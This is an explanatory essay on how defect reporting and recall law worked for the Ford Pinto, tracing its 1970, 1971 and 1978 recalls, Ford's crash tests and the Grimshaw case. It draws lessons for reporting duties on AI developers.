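# Defect Reporting and Recall for AI Systems, and the Record of the Ford Pinto

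## How a safety defect comes to be reported and recalled

The Ford Pinto was a subcompact car built in North America from 1970 to 1980. It went on sale on September 11, 1970. Ford recalled it for a sticking throttle 49 days after launch and for engine fires 199 days after launch. The fuel tank could also rupture and burn when another vehicle struck the Pinto from behind, but Ford did not recall the car for this defect until June 1978, seven years and nine months after sales began. The central duty to disclose defects hardly changed during that time.

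In a recall, a manufacturer notifies owners and the regulator that a product has a safety defect and offers a remedy. US law has required carmakers to notify owners of safety defects since 1966. Legislators have begun to write reporting duties for AI developers. The Ford Pinto is a useful test of how such duties work because, under the same rule, Ford disclosed two defects quickly but there was a long delay over the third.

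### From failure to remedy

Evidence of a failure reaches the maker first, through a crash test, a run of warranty claims, a dealer's complaint or a lawsuit. Someone in the company then has to judge whether the evidence amounts to a safety defect. If it does, the company tells the regulator and the owners, and its dealers fix the cars. Writing letters and ordering parts takes weeks or months, but the judgment can take years, and the recall can't start until someone makes it. A regulator can make the judgment instead, but most of the evidence it needs is in the maker's files.

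The judgment is harder for some kinds of fault than for others. A noncompliance is a failure to meet a specific, testable safety standard, so the maker and the regulator know what is in dispute even when they disagree about a test result. In May 1971, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, announced that eight of twelve Mansfield tires of one size had failed the endurance test in federal Standard 109 (NHTSA, 1971). Mansfield recalled about 80,000 tires. Goodyear disputed the results when nine of twenty of its tires failed a strength test under the same standard, but it paid $18,000 to settle.

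A defect is a fault in design, manufacture or performance that creates an unreasonable safety risk, whether or not it breaks a standard. A car can therefore pass every test and still have one. NHTSA's report for December 1970 listed five cars tested under Standard 301, which covered fuel tanks and their connections. All five, including a Ford Galaxie, passed. The tests showed that the cars met the standard, but not whether any of their tanks was unsafe in a kind of crash the standard did not cover.

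Reports to a regulator differ in a similar way. A defect report is the maker's formal notice to NHTSA that a defect exists, so someone must already have decided that it does. An early-warning report is routine data on deaths, claims, complaints and repairs that a maker must submit on a schedule, even if it denies that anything is wrong. A maker must file an incident report after a specified event, such as a crash or an injury, whatever it thinks of the cause. Only the defect report existed in the Pinto's day. NHTSA first issued its early-warning rules in 2002, according to its *Early Warning Reporting Regulations*.

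### The law that governed the Pinto

Section 113 of the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* originally required a maker to notify purchasers of any defect "which he determines, in good faith, relates to motor vehicle safety", and to do so "within a reasonable time after such manufacturer has discovered such defect". Judge Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, traced the clause to an amendment by Senator Walter Mondale, who had seen evidence that carmakers either told owners nothing or wrote to them about unspecified "improvements".

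The duty thus began when the company itself concluded that a safety defect existed, and "reasonable time" had no fixed length. Congress defined "defect" almost circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". Its definition of motor vehicle safety was more useful because it covered both the unreasonable risk of accidents and the unreasonable risk of death or injury "in the event accidents do occur". A fuel tank that burst in a collision could therefore fall under the Act even if it had not caused the collision.

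The notice had to describe the defect and how to repair it, and evaluate the risk. The maker sent it by certified mail to the first purchaser, and to a later owner only if the warranty had passed to them, so many people who bought a car second-hand would never receive one. Makers also had to send the government copies of whatever they wrote to dealers or purchasers about any defect, so officials learned through this rule only about defects that a maker had already decided to write about.

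The Secretary responsible (of Commerce at first, later of Transportation) could also find a defect or a noncompliance himself, based on tests, an investigation or the makers' bulletins. He then had to give the maker his findings and the information behind them, and the maker could answer. If he was not persuaded, he had to direct the maker to notify purchasers, but he could not order a free repair. If the maker refused to notify them, the government had to sue and, as Leventhal explained, prove the defect from the beginning in a federal trial.

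In 1971 NHTSA added a deadline with Part 573 of its rules, which created the defect report and made it due within five working days after a defect "has been determined to be safety related". The truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days because its computers could not produce some of the figures in time. In a letter for the agency, *FMVSR Interpretation*, Carter (1971) refused and pointed out that a maker could send missing details later. Part 573 took effect on October 1, 1971, according to another agency letter, *FMVSR Interpretation* (Schneider, 1971). Both early Pinto recalls came before that date, so the five-day deadline cannot explain their speed. A later text of *49 C.F.R. Part 573*, in the *Code of Federal Regulations*, gives makers the same five days to report a noncompliance.

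Congress rewrote the recall provisions in the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, most of which took effect on December 26, 1974. The amendments kept the good-faith determination, but a maker that found a safety defect now had to notify the Secretary as well as the owners, and had to repair the car free, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation. Free repair had previously been at the maker's discretion, according to a 1973 Senate Commerce Committee report that the White House filed with President Gerald Ford's *Statement by the President* (1974) on signing the bill. Notices now went to registered owners, including those who had bought second-hand.

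The amendments also let any interested person petition for a proceeding on whether to order a recall. The Secretary had to grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish his reasons if he denied it, but a petition could not by itself force a recall.

Before 1975, a company that found a safety defect only had to notify its customers by letter. After that it also had to repair the defect for free, which helped owners but made finding a defect much more expensive for the company. Congress limited the free remedy to vehicles first bought no more than eight years before the notice, so a company could save money by delaying. The earliest Pintos would have begun to pass that limit in September 1978, three months after the fuel-tank recall.

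### What counts as a defect, and what counts as knowing

For most of the Pinto's first five years, no appeals court had defined a defect. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was the first to do so, in the 1975 case usually called "Wheels", for which Leventhal wrote the opinion. The case concerned three-piece wheels that General Motors (GM) had fitted to about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years. Some of the wheels broke apart in use.

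The case shows how long a dispute over a defect could last under the 1966 Act. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported an accident to the government in September 1968. GM's records then showed 53 wheel failures, which the company blamed on owners who overloaded their trucks. In 1969 it warned owners about overloading and offered free wheels for the roughly 50,000 trucks that carried campers or other special bodies, but it admitted no defect. On November 4, 1970, five days after Ford's throttle recall, the government directed GM to notify the remaining owners. GM refused, the government sued, and in 1975 Leventhal sent the case back to the trial court with the central question still undecided.

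Leventhal wrote that a vehicle or part has a defect if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse and poor maintenance that a maker can reasonably foresee, such as overloading a truck. It excludes ordinary age and wear, so a worn-out brake lining is not a defect. Leventhal thus rejected the trial judge's view that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever had caused them. He also rejected GM's view that only failures in trucks used within its specifications should count.

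He also divided the burden of proof. For a part that should last as long as the vehicle, the government must show a significant number of failures but need not identify an engineering fault. The maker can still win by proving that the failures came from gross abuse it could not have foreseen. The government had gathered 160 sworn statements from owners reporting 436 failures, and its statistician projected that contacting every owner known to have reported a failure would have raised the total to 1,503. That is about one failure for every 540 of the 810,000 wheels GM had installed, and Leventhal accepted it as significant. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), later read "significant" to mean only more than a trivial number. In 1977, the D.C. Circuit considered the words "relates to motor vehicle safety" in *United States v.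 General Motors Corporation*, a dispute over steering parts in old Cadillacs. The majority held that the government should have won without a trial.

These rulings made it easier for the government to prove a defect, but they did less about companies that had evidence of a defect and never concluded that one existed. Read literally, the statute rewarded such companies, because a maker had to give notice only if it determined that there was a safety defect. In the 1980s, the federal district court in Washington rejected that reading in litigation over the brakes of GM's X-cars, a line of compacts. The court held that a maker must give notice when it actually determines that a safety defect exists and also when it should have determined this. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats a company as knowing what a reasonable reader would have concluded from the company's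 own evidence.

The constructive-knowledge doctrine closes the loophole in principle, but in practice someone outside the company has to find the evidence and persuade a court, usually years later, that the maker should have reached its conclusion by some earlier date. GM won the X-car case on the facts, and the rulings came too late for the Pinto. The U.S. Code still ties the duty to a maker that "decides in good faith that the defect is related to motor vehicle safety", so the doctrine still depends on how courts read those words.

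### Six questions for any reporting rule

The choices that Congress and NHTSA made for cars arise in every rule on defect reporting and recall, including those for AI. Six questions identify these choices.

1. What triggers the duty? The trigger can be a fact that an outsider could verify, such as a failed test or a death, or it can be the maker's own finding, as in 1966.
2. How severe must the failure be? The threshold may be a number of deaths, a sum of money or a phrase like "unreasonable risk". It also decides whether a near miss counts, meaning a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not.
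3. How long does the maker have? The starting point matters more than the length. Five working days is strict, but under Part 573 they began only when someone had determined that the defect was safety related.
4. Whom must the maker tell? Owners, the regulator and the public each do different things with the news.
5. Who can check? In 1966 officials could enter factories and inspect records relevant to compliance. The 1974 amendments added subpoenas, written questions that a company had to answer, and the power to impound a crashed car for up to 72 hours.
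6. What does silence cost?

Ford risked only a small civil penalty if it stayed silent about a defect in the Pinto. In 1966 Congress set the penalty at up to $1,000 per vehicle, with a ceiling of $400,000 for any related series of violations, so a maker reached the ceiling at 400 cars. Ford built about 350,000 Pintos in 1971, and the most it could have paid for staying silent about all of them was a little over a dollar a car. The 1974 amendments doubled the ceiling and made the maker pay for repairs. In the Wheels case, the trial judge ordered GM to pay $100,000, or about 67 cents for each of the estimated 150,000 trucks still in dispute, and GM appealed. Damages in private lawsuits could be far higher, but only if an injured person sued and won.

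### What a recall can mean for an AI system

A car owner usually has to bring the car to a dealer for a recall repair, so the recall depends on a letter telling the owner to do so. When an AI system runs on its developer's servers, the developer can update it by correcting the model or changing the instructions and filters around it. The developer can also roll the system back to an earlier version, restrict it by switching off a feature or refusing one kind of request, or withdraw it. Any of these changes can reach every user within hours, and the developer can make them without telling anyone.

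The remedy therefore costs little compared with a car recall, and the notice is easy to skip. The notice still matters because a fix changes only how the system behaves afterward. Someone who has already acted on a faulty answer, or a business that built a product on the faulty model, may have no other way to learn that something needs checking.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run a copy. These developers can release a corrected version and urge people to switch, but they cannot change or retrieve the copies that others already have.

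## The Pinto recalls of 1970 and 1971

Ford recalled the Pinto in 1970 because the throttle could stick open, and in 1971 because fuel vapors could catch fire in the engine compartment, at the opposite end of the car from the fuel tank. Neither recall concerned the tank. The 1971 recall is easy to confuse with the 1978 tank recall because both involved fire and NHTSA filed both under "Fuel System, Gasoline". Conceptcarz, a website that reprints the agency's notes on each model, lists the 1971 recall under the carburetor and the 1978 recall under the tank assembly.

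### The sticking throttle

On October 30, 1970, Ford announced a recall of 26,000 early Pintos with the 1600 cc engine, the smaller of the two on offer, because their throttles could stick open. The accelerator pedal opens the throttle, the valve that controls how much air and fuel the engine takes in, through a mechanical linkage. When a driver pressed the pedal more than halfway down, something could obstruct the linkage and hold the throttle open after the driver released the pedal. NHTSA's note on the recall (70V134) gives the remedy as "correct by modifying where necessary", which implies that dealers inspected every car and modified only some.

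An Associated Press report from the following March attributed the recall to complaints about sticking pedals. NHTSA received Ford's report on November 10, seven working days after the announcement, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Ford Motor Company Recalls Reported in 1970*, which draws on the agency's data. The agency logged another Ford recall, for brake parts, the same day, and it had logged five on September 25. Ford or the agency probably handled the paperwork in batches, so these dates are a poor guide to when Ford made its decisions.

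Ford made ten recalls in 1970, covering about 256,000 vehicles. One, for seat-belt retractors, was more than three times the size of the throttle recall. By then the company routinely wrote to owners about faulty parts.

### Fires in the air cleaner

Ford announced the second recall on March 29, 1971, covering every Pinto built through March 19. Fuel vapors could build up in the air cleaner, which filters air before it enters the carburetor and mixes with fuel. If the engine backfired through the carburetor, the flame could ignite the vapors. The repair was again a modification. Ford told the Chicago Tribune that it had found the danger by investigating complaints. NHTSA lists the recall as number 71V045.

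Sources give four different figures for the size of this recall. The Tribune reported about 204,000 cars in the United States, 13,000 in Canada and 2,500 overseas. These add up to 219,500, which is the source of the "220,000" in many later accounts. The Associated Press wrote of about 165,000 American owners. Dealers had probably not yet sold most of the other 39,000 US cars. The federal figure, in Vehicle Safety Recalls, is 215,823. That could be a corrected US count, or it could include Canadian cars, since the Tribune's US and Canadian figures add up to 217,000. The entry has no breakdown that would show which is right.

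The recall was large by any of these counts. The worldwide total was about 62% of the 352,402 Pintos that Ford built for 1971. By comparison, a Ford recall for steering gearboxes that February covered 9,503 vehicles, and one for seat belts in May covered 420, according to another list from Vehicle Safety Recalls. Owners of the 26,000 cars recalled earlier over their throttles had to go to the dealer a second time.

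### The other recalls of the 1971 car

VehicleFlaws' *1971 FORD PINTO* lists five federal recalls for that model year, and only the last concerned the fuel tank.

| Recall | Date Ford notified owners or announced it | Fault | Vehicles | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70V114 | September 22, 1970 | Wrong year on the certification label | 4,188 | New label |
| 70V134 | October 30, 1970 | Throttle could stick open | 26,000 | Modify where necessary |
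| 71V045 | March 29, 1971 | Backfire could ignite vapors in the air cleaner | 215,823 | Modify |
| 71V111 | June 28, 1971 | Gasoline in the brake fluid | 4,225 | Flush and refill the brakes |
| 78V143 | June 9, 1978 | Tank could leak after a rear impact | 1,400,000 | Longer filler pipe and a plastic shield |

The label recall came before the throttle recall. Ford wrote to owners about the labels only 11 days after the Pinto went on sale, according to Justia's *FORD PINTO 1971*. The labels gave the month of manufacture as August 1971 instead of August 1970. The mistake was indisputable but posed little obvious danger.

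### What owners learned, and who paid

Ford's public statements about the throttle and the air cleaner each named the part and described when it could fail. That was a clear improvement on the vague letters that carmakers had sent before the 1966 Act. The federal entries and press reports do not give the wording of Ford's two letters to owners.

Ford probably paid for both repairs, though the evidence is thin. A spokesman declined to tell the Tribune what the engine-fire recall would cost, which suggests that the company expected to pay. Vehicle Safety Recalls states that the repair is free under federal law, but this has been the law only since the 1974 amendments. Before then, owners sometimes had to pay, as with a faulty heater in the Chevrolet Corvair.

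### When Ford first knew

There is no reliable date for when Ford first learned of either fault. The press reports mention complaints but not when they began, and the federal entries give no history of the problem.

Owners could not have complained about the Pinto before it went on sale, so their first complaints came at most 49 days before the throttle recall and at most 199 days before the engine-fire recall. Ford could have known about either fault for longer if its engineers had seen it in testing before the launch, or for a much shorter time if the first complaints came in late.

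The engine-fire recall covered cars built through March 19, and Ford announced it ten days later. The most likely reason for that cutoff is that Ford had changed the part on the assembly line by then. If so, the company had found the cause and a remedy at least ten days before it told the public.

Conceptcarz gives August 1, 1970 as the date of Ford's report on the engine fires, which is almost certainly wrong because the car went on sale about six weeks later. The field apparently holds production dates. For the tank recall, which Ford did not make until 1978, the site lists August 1971. For the brake-fluid recall it lists May 1, 1971, which Justia gives as the start of production of the affected cars. The recorded production dates are not always right either. Justia's dates for the label recall begin in August 1971, ten months after Ford had written to the owners. NHTSA did not add that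 entry to its database until October 1979, which may explain the mistake.

The brake-fluid recall is the best evidence that Ford could act quickly once it knew of a fault. If Justia's dates are correct, Ford built the first contaminated car no earlier than May 1, 1971 and notified owners on June 28, so it had known about the contamination for at most 58 days by then.

### Why these faults were easy to report

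Both of the larger faults appeared in ordinary driving. According to NHTSA's notes, one needed only a firm press on the accelerator and the other a backfire. A driver whose throttle sticks will usually survive to complain, and the complaint will clearly be about the car. A tank that leaks only when another vehicle hits it produces fewer complaints, and each involves a second driver whose speed may seem to explain the result. This comparison is an inference, but it fits press reports that complaints prompted both early recalls.

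The federal notes show that each fault also had a single cause, which Ford could describe in a sentence. Once Ford had traced the complaints to a linkage or an air cleaner, there was little left to dispute. A throttle that stays open when the driver lets go is an "unreasonable risk" on any reading of the phrase, and Ford could see that without comparing the Pinto with other small cars.

The repairs seem to have been modest, although the records describe them only as modifications and Ford did not disclose their cost. A modest repair cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Ford could also reduce the danger from the fuel tank cheaply, though it could not promise to remove it. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, gave NHTSA a scan of Ford's 1978 papers on the tank recall (Ditlow, 2011, *PE10-031 Docket Submission*). Ford told owners by letter that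 fitting the new parts would take less than an hour. It also admitted that the parts would not bring the older cars up to the level of the 1977 models in meeting the federal rear-impact standard.

The number of cars does not explain the difference either. In March 1971 Ford recalled every Pinto it had built up to ten days earlier, because of a fire risk. The fault must have been in a part's design or specification, because a mistake by one shift of workers would not have affected every car. But Ford could replace an air cleaner without changing the car's structure. The fuel tank sat between the rear axle and the bumper, so its safety in a crash depended on the layout of the whole rear end. Calling that layout a defect would have raised doubts about the cars Ford was still building and about other small cars with the same layout. No document from the early recalls shows Ford weighing this,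 so it is only a plausible inference.

A later recall partly supports this. Ford had assembled some 1977 Pintos with the wrong nuts on a rear bumper bracket, and in a rear-end collision the nuts could cut into the fuel tank. Auto Recalls for Consumers reprints the notice, which warned of fire and serious injury, much like the notice for the 1978 tank recall. In both cases the tank could leak after a rear impact, but the 1977 fault was an assembly error that a dealer could correct by replacing hardware. The comparison is imperfect because by then Ford had to meet a federal rear-impact test and the safety of the Pinto's tank had become a public controversy.

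### The recall of April 1978

In April 1978, about two months before the tank recall, NHTSA received a report from Ford about a different fuel leak. In a frontal crash, fuel could escape where the fuel line joined the fuel pump in the engine compartment. The recall, number 78V069, covered 284,000 vehicles, and dealers fitted two extension plates to the front bumper brackets to protect the connection. Vehicle Safety Recalls reprints the notice, which states that the vehicles "fail to conform" to Standard 301, the federal rule on fuel leaks.

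The notice does not list the models. The recall probably covered some Pintos, because VehicleFlaws' *1976 FORD PINTO* lists a recall under bumpers, the category NHTSA used for this one. The category alone does not prove this, since the recall over the wrong nuts also came under bumpers. This recall did not cover 1971 Pintos.

This was a noncompliance with Standard 301, which limited how much fuel a car could lose in a specified crash, so nobody had to decide whether the leak created an unreasonable risk. The brakes of the Austin America, a small British import, had also failed to meet a federal standard. NHTSA (1972) reported that the cars took more than 900 feet to stop, when the standard allowed 646. The maker, British Leyland, acknowledged the failure, traced it to the wrong springs in a brake valve, and recalled more than 41,000 cars.

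If a company disputes a test result, as Goodyear did, another test can often settle the dispute, but an argument about whether a risk is reasonable can last as long as the company is willing to continue it.

The April recall is weaker evidence about how quickly Ford acted. The notice does not give the date of the failed test or the name of whoever ran it. NHTSA was already investigating the Pinto's tank, which gave Ford an extra reason to deal promptly with any other fuel leak.

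Standard 301 did not cover rear impacts until the 1977 model year, so no federal rear-impact test had applied to the older Pintos, and whether their tanks were defective remained a matter of judgment. When Ford reported the tank recall to NHTSA in June 1978, it wrote that it was acting "despite our disagreement" with the agency's finding of an unreasonable risk.

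## What Ford knew about the Pinto fuel tank, and what the law made it report

The Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle with little to protect it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), an appeal over a 1972 Pinto that burned, the California Court of Appeal found that the car had only 9 or 10 inches of crush space, less than any other American car. Crush space is the room a car's rear has to fold up in a collision. The bumper was hardly more than a chrome strip, and the body lacked the steel members that stiffened the rear of Ford's overseas cars. The differential housing, the gear case in the middle of the axle, sat just ahead of the tank and had an exposed flange and a row of bolt heads.

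When another vehicle hit the Pinto from behind, the rear of the body folded and pushed the tank forward. If the tank moved far enough, the filler pipe pulled out of it. Ford's 1978 repair instructions, among the papers that Ditlow gave NHTSA, show that screws held the pipe's outer end to the body, while its inner end slid through a seal into the tank. The tank could also hit the differential housing, where the flange or a bolt could puncture the tank's front face. In at least one of Ford's crash tests, seams between the wheel wells and the floor also split, and gasoline ran into the passenger compartment.

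In September 1967 the aircraft company Fairchild Hiller told the Department of Transportation that a fuel tank was best protected above the rear axle, according to FindLaw's *Gas Tank Fires*. But a tank there takes up trunk space, and Wikipedia notes that it would not have worked in the hatchback or the station wagon. Richard Epstein, a law professor who wrote about Ford's 1980 criminal trial in Indiana, pointed out that most of the industry put the tank behind the axle and that Ford's chief engineer had wanted it as far from the passengers as possible. That was a respectable reason. Even *Final Design and Implementation Plan for Evaluating the Effectiveness of FMVSS 301* (1977), a study for NHTSA by the Center for the Environment and Man that favored the space above the axle, warned that a tank nearer the passengers would endanger them more if it burned. The tank's position therefore proves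 little about what Ford knew, and Ford's crash tests are much better evidence.

### The missing rear-impact test

Federal Standard 301 first applied to cars on January 1, 1968. Its only crash test was a frontal one, in which a car with a nearly full tank hit a wall at 30 miles per hour and could leak no more than an ounce of fuel a minute afterward.

The government had planned to add a rear-impact test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Status Report* (1973) gives the history as the institute's president, William Haddon, told it to a House hearing. In October 1967 the Department of Transportation announced that it would write a rear-impact rule. In January 1969 it proposed requiring every new car built from January 1, 1970 to survive a 20 mph rear impact with a barrier without hazardous leakage. The proposed rule would have covered every Pinto, but the department never adopted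 it.

In August 1970, weeks before the Pinto went on sale, the government proposed a harder test. Cars would have to withstand a rear impact with a fixed barrier, in effect a wall, at 20 mph if built in 1972 and at 30 mph if built after January 1, 1973. The government did not adopt this proposal either. By 1973 NHTSA had published plans that put the rule off until at least September 1976.

The final rule first applied to 1977 models. In the test the Federal Register (2003) describes, a 4,000-pound barrier moving at 30 mph struck the back of the car. The car could lose at most one ounce of fuel by weight during the crash, five ounces in the next five minutes, and one ounce per minute in the 25 minutes after that.

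A moving barrier does less damage than a wall at the same speed because some of its energy goes into pushing the struck car along the road. If a 4,000-pound barrier hits a 2,000-pound car at 30 mph and the two move off together, the energy left to crush metal is about what the car would absorb by backing into a wall at 24 or 25 mph. So the 1977 rule was easier to meet than the 30 mph wall test proposed in 1970, but probably somewhat harder than the 21 mph wall test that a production Pinto had already failed.

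### What the crash tests showed

Ford crash-tested prototypes and two production Pintos, partly to see whether the car would meet the proposed rule. The appeals court described the failures, and CaseBriefsCo's case summary, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, also covers the modified cars that passed.

| Car | Rear impact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes with the Pinto's mechanical parts | Moving barrier, 21 mph | Tank driven forward and punctured; leak above the proposed limit |
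| Production Pinto | Fixed barrier, 21 mph | Filler neck torn out; bolt head punctured the tank |
| Car with a rubber bladder in the tank | Fixed barrier, 21 mph | Bladder held the fuel despite punctures |
| Pinto with two lengthwise steel members added | Fixed barrier, 20 mph | No leak |
| Car with the tank above the axle | Fixed barrier, 31 mph | Passed |

Ford ran at least one of these tests after the car was on sale. *1978*, a textbook chapter about the recall, describes a confidential report by Ford engineer H. P. Snider on a standard Pinto that hit a concrete wall backward at 21 mph within a few months of the launch. In 91 milliseconds, the rear end crushed by 18 inches, about twice the crush space that the court later described. The filler pipe came out, and the tank leaked through a puncture. This is probably the production-car test in the court's account, since the speed, the wall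 and both failures match.

*Pinto Madness* (1977), the Mother Jones article that made the tank notorious, counted eleven crash tests before production began, at an average of 31 mph. The tank stayed intact in only three cars, each of which had an added part. The count is damaging, but many of those tests must have been well above the 20 mph that the government first proposed to require. The failures at 21 mph are stronger evidence because they happened almost exactly at the proposed speed and cheap changes prevented them.

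No rule required Ford to send any of these results to NHTSA. Ford had not sold the prototypes, so they put no owner at risk. People were already driving the production Pinto, and Snider's report was evidence of a known failure in it, but the duty to notify began only when the maker itself determined that the car had a defect. An engineer who recorded that a tank burst had not made that determination, and the law set no deadline for Ford to make it. Inspectors could examine records relevant to compliance with a standard, but the standard included only a frontal test, so a rear-impact test was hardly relevant. Ford could also comment on the proposed rule without handing over its own results.

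### The price of a fix, and the decision to wait

The appeals court listed what each change would have cost per car, from evidence at the trial.

| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Smooth differential housing, without exposed bolts | $2.10 |
| Shield between the housing and the tank | $2.35 |
| Stronger rear bumper | $2.60 |
| Lengthwise steel members | $2.40 |
| Steel cross-members | $1.80 |
| Padded "flak suit" around the tank | $4.00 |
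| Tank within a tank, placed over the axle | $5.08 to $5.79 |
| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8.00 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| Tank over the axle with a protective barrier | $9.95 |

The smooth housing, the stronger bumper, both sets of steel members and the extra crush space together cost $15.30, less than 1% of the price of the cheapest Pinto. The court accepted that these five changes would have kept the tank safe when a car the size of a Ford Galaxie hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 mph. Adding a bladder or a shield raised the figure to between 40 and 45 mph. Some of the items are less certain than they appear in the table. Witnesses at the trial disagreed about whether a bladder was practical in the early 1970s, and eight more inches of crush space would have meant redesigning the back of the car.

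In April 1971, Ford managers at a product review meeting discussed a paper called "Fuel System Integrity Program Financial Review". In it, company engineers estimated the cost of bringing Ford's cars up to the proposed federal standards. They recommended waiting until 1976 to add flak suits or bladders, at $4 to $8 a car, which would save $20.9 million. Ford had announced the recall for engine fires on March 29, and it wrote to owners about that separate hazard within about a month of this meeting.

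The plan shows that managers treated tank protection as a cost of meeting a future rule. On that view, waiting for the rule was a sensible way to save money, and managers never had to ask whether cars already on the road were defective. The plan covered all of Ford's cars, so it doesn't show that anyone had singled out the Pinto as dangerous. Ford did not have to report the paper to anyone. Makers had to send the government copies of what they wrote to dealers and purchasers about a defect, but this paper was an internal financial review.

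By May 1973 part of the problem was public anyway. For the House hearing, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had driven a 1973 Datsun into the back of a parked 1973 Pinto at 38.5 mph. The Pinto's differential housing tore a corner of the tank, which leaked more than a quart a minute. A quart of gasoline weighs about 25 ounces, so the leak was about 25 times the one ounce a minute that the later standard would allow after the first five minutes.

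NHTSA could therefore have learned of the puncture from a film shown to Congress. The Institute struck six different models at between 36 and 40 mph and all six leaked, so the test was less alarming for Ford than it sounds. A shock absorber bracket on the Chevrolet Vega ruptured its tank, and the Toyota Corona caught fire. Only Ford's tests showed that the Pinto's tank failed at about half those speeds.

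### The recall office

In 1973 Ford's recall office began to receive reports of Pintos that had burned after low-speed rear-end collisions. *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 1992) describes how the office handled them. Dennis Gioia was Ford's recall coordinator at the time and later became a professor of management.

Field representatives sent in reports on every kind of failure, and Gioia had also taken over about 100 recall campaigns already under way, so he had to sort new reports quickly. He treated a failure as a possible recall if it appeared in many reports or if he could trace it directly to a cause, such as a broken part. The Pinto fires met neither condition, because there were few of them and no part had obviously failed before the crash. As far as the file showed, a car had been hit from behind and had burned, which was terrible but might happen to any small car.

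The sticking throttle and the air-cleaner fires of 1970 and 1971 would have passed this screen easily. Gioia's account is the best direct evidence that Ford's routine for finding defects worked well for faults that appeared in ordinary driving but poorly for a tank that failed only in a collision.

The emphasis on frequency was especially unsuited to fires. The Center for the Environment and Man estimated that only about one motor vehicle accident in a thousand led to a fire. A model could catch fire several times as often as its rivals and still produce only a handful of reports a year, so an office that waited for a large number of reports would act only after many people had burned. The screen needed to account for how severe each failure was, but by Gioia's account it gave severity little weight.

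Gioia saw the wreck of a burned Pinto, which disturbed him, and he eventually asked his colleagues to consider the case. They voted not to recommend a recall, and he voted with them. The group was responsible for deciding whether the car had a defect, but it did not yet know about the crash tests from before the launch. Those tests were the company's best evidence, and other Ford engineers had held it for about three years.

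When the test results reached the recall office, the group reviewed the Pinto again. Its members compared the car with other subcompacts and found that it was the worst, though not by much. They concluded that they could not justify recalling a car so similar to others on the market, and voted against a recall a second time.

That comparison was reasonable for a company, but it was a doubtful reading of the law. The test under the 1966 Act was whether a car posed an unreasonable risk, and nothing in the Act excused a maker whose competitors' cars were nearly as bad. If several models had tanks that burst at low speed, they may all have needed a recall. But in 1973 no court of appeals had yet said what a defect was, and the government had repeatedly declined to require any rear-impact protection. Gioia judged that his actions were legal and probably ethical by the standards of the time, but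 had doubts about whether they were moral. He was writing about his own conduct almost twenty years later, so some of the detail may be reconstruction. The account is hardly self-serving, though, since he puts himself among those who voted against a recall.

Ford did not have to tell NHTSA about the fires, the two votes, or the comparison. The five-day reporting deadline in Part 573 never started because both votes went against a recall. A maker that found no defect did not have to file a report, explain its reasons, or record that it had considered the question.

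### The Grush-Saunby paper

The best-known document in the Pinto story is a 1973 paper by two Ford analysts, Grush and Saunby, which compared the costs and benefits of a proposed federal requirement on fuel leaks when a car rolls over. Ford intended the paper for NHTSA, as part of its case against the requirement.

The costs were simple. The analysts assumed that the necessary change would cost $11 a vehicle on 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, which makes 12.5 million × $11, or $137.5 million. For the benefits they assumed that the rule would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 burned vehicles:

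- deaths: 180 × $200,000 = $36.0 million
- injuries: 180 × $67,000 = $12.1 million
- vehicles: 2,100 × $700 = $1.5 million

The benefits totaled about $49.5 million, so the costs were nearly three times as large. The $200,000 was NHTSA's figure for the cost to society of a traffic death. On the paper's other assumptions, the rule would have broken even at about $690,000 per death.

The paper cannot support the claim, made in many accounts, that Ford left the Pinto's tank alone because of this sum. A teaching note from AGSM, an Australian business school, makes this claim after working through the arithmetic. According to WardsAuto, which draws on research by the law professor Gary Schwartz, the paper dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, covered American vehicles in general, and did not compare the cost of a redesign with the cost of being sued. It also came about three years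 after Ford had settled the Pinto's design.

Weighing lives against dollars was normal in arguments over federal rules. According to *1978*, which draws here on the writer of the Mother Jones article, Ford and federal officials had informally agreed in 1966 that carmakers could use cost-benefit analysis in safety decisions. Ford was therefore lobbying the regulator with the regulator's own method, though it's fair to object to that method or to the $11 figure.

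The paper matters for defect reporting mainly because it shows that Ford could choose what to send NHTSA. Ford sent a detailed estimate of burn deaths across the national fleet because it helped the company's case. It did not have to attach the 21 mph tests of its own car, which would not have helped.

### The Grimshaw verdict

The financial review of April 1971 was the internal document that did count in court. The case arose from a crash on May 28, 1972. Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway because its carburetor float had soaked up gasoline and sunk, and a 1962 Ford Galaxie hit it from behind. She died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body.

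In February 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. Gray's family received $559,680 in compensation. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and in 1981 the appeals court upheld the result. It held that malice under California law included a conscious disregard of the probability of injury to others, and that the jury could reasonably find that Ford had shown it by deciding to build the car after seeing the test results. The court also thought the jury could infer from the 1971 review that managers had delayed a fix costing $4 to $8 per car in order to raise profits.

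The opinion is less reliable as history than it looks, because Ford was appealing a verdict and the judges had to read all the evidence in the way most favorable to the plaintiffs, who had won. They put the Galaxie's speed at impact at 28 to 37 mph. Ford had argued at trial that the Galaxie never braked and was going faster than 50 mph, and Schwartz found a great deal of evidence on each side. The difference was decisive because the plaintiffs accepted that even the best fuel system of the time would not have survived a 50 mph collision.

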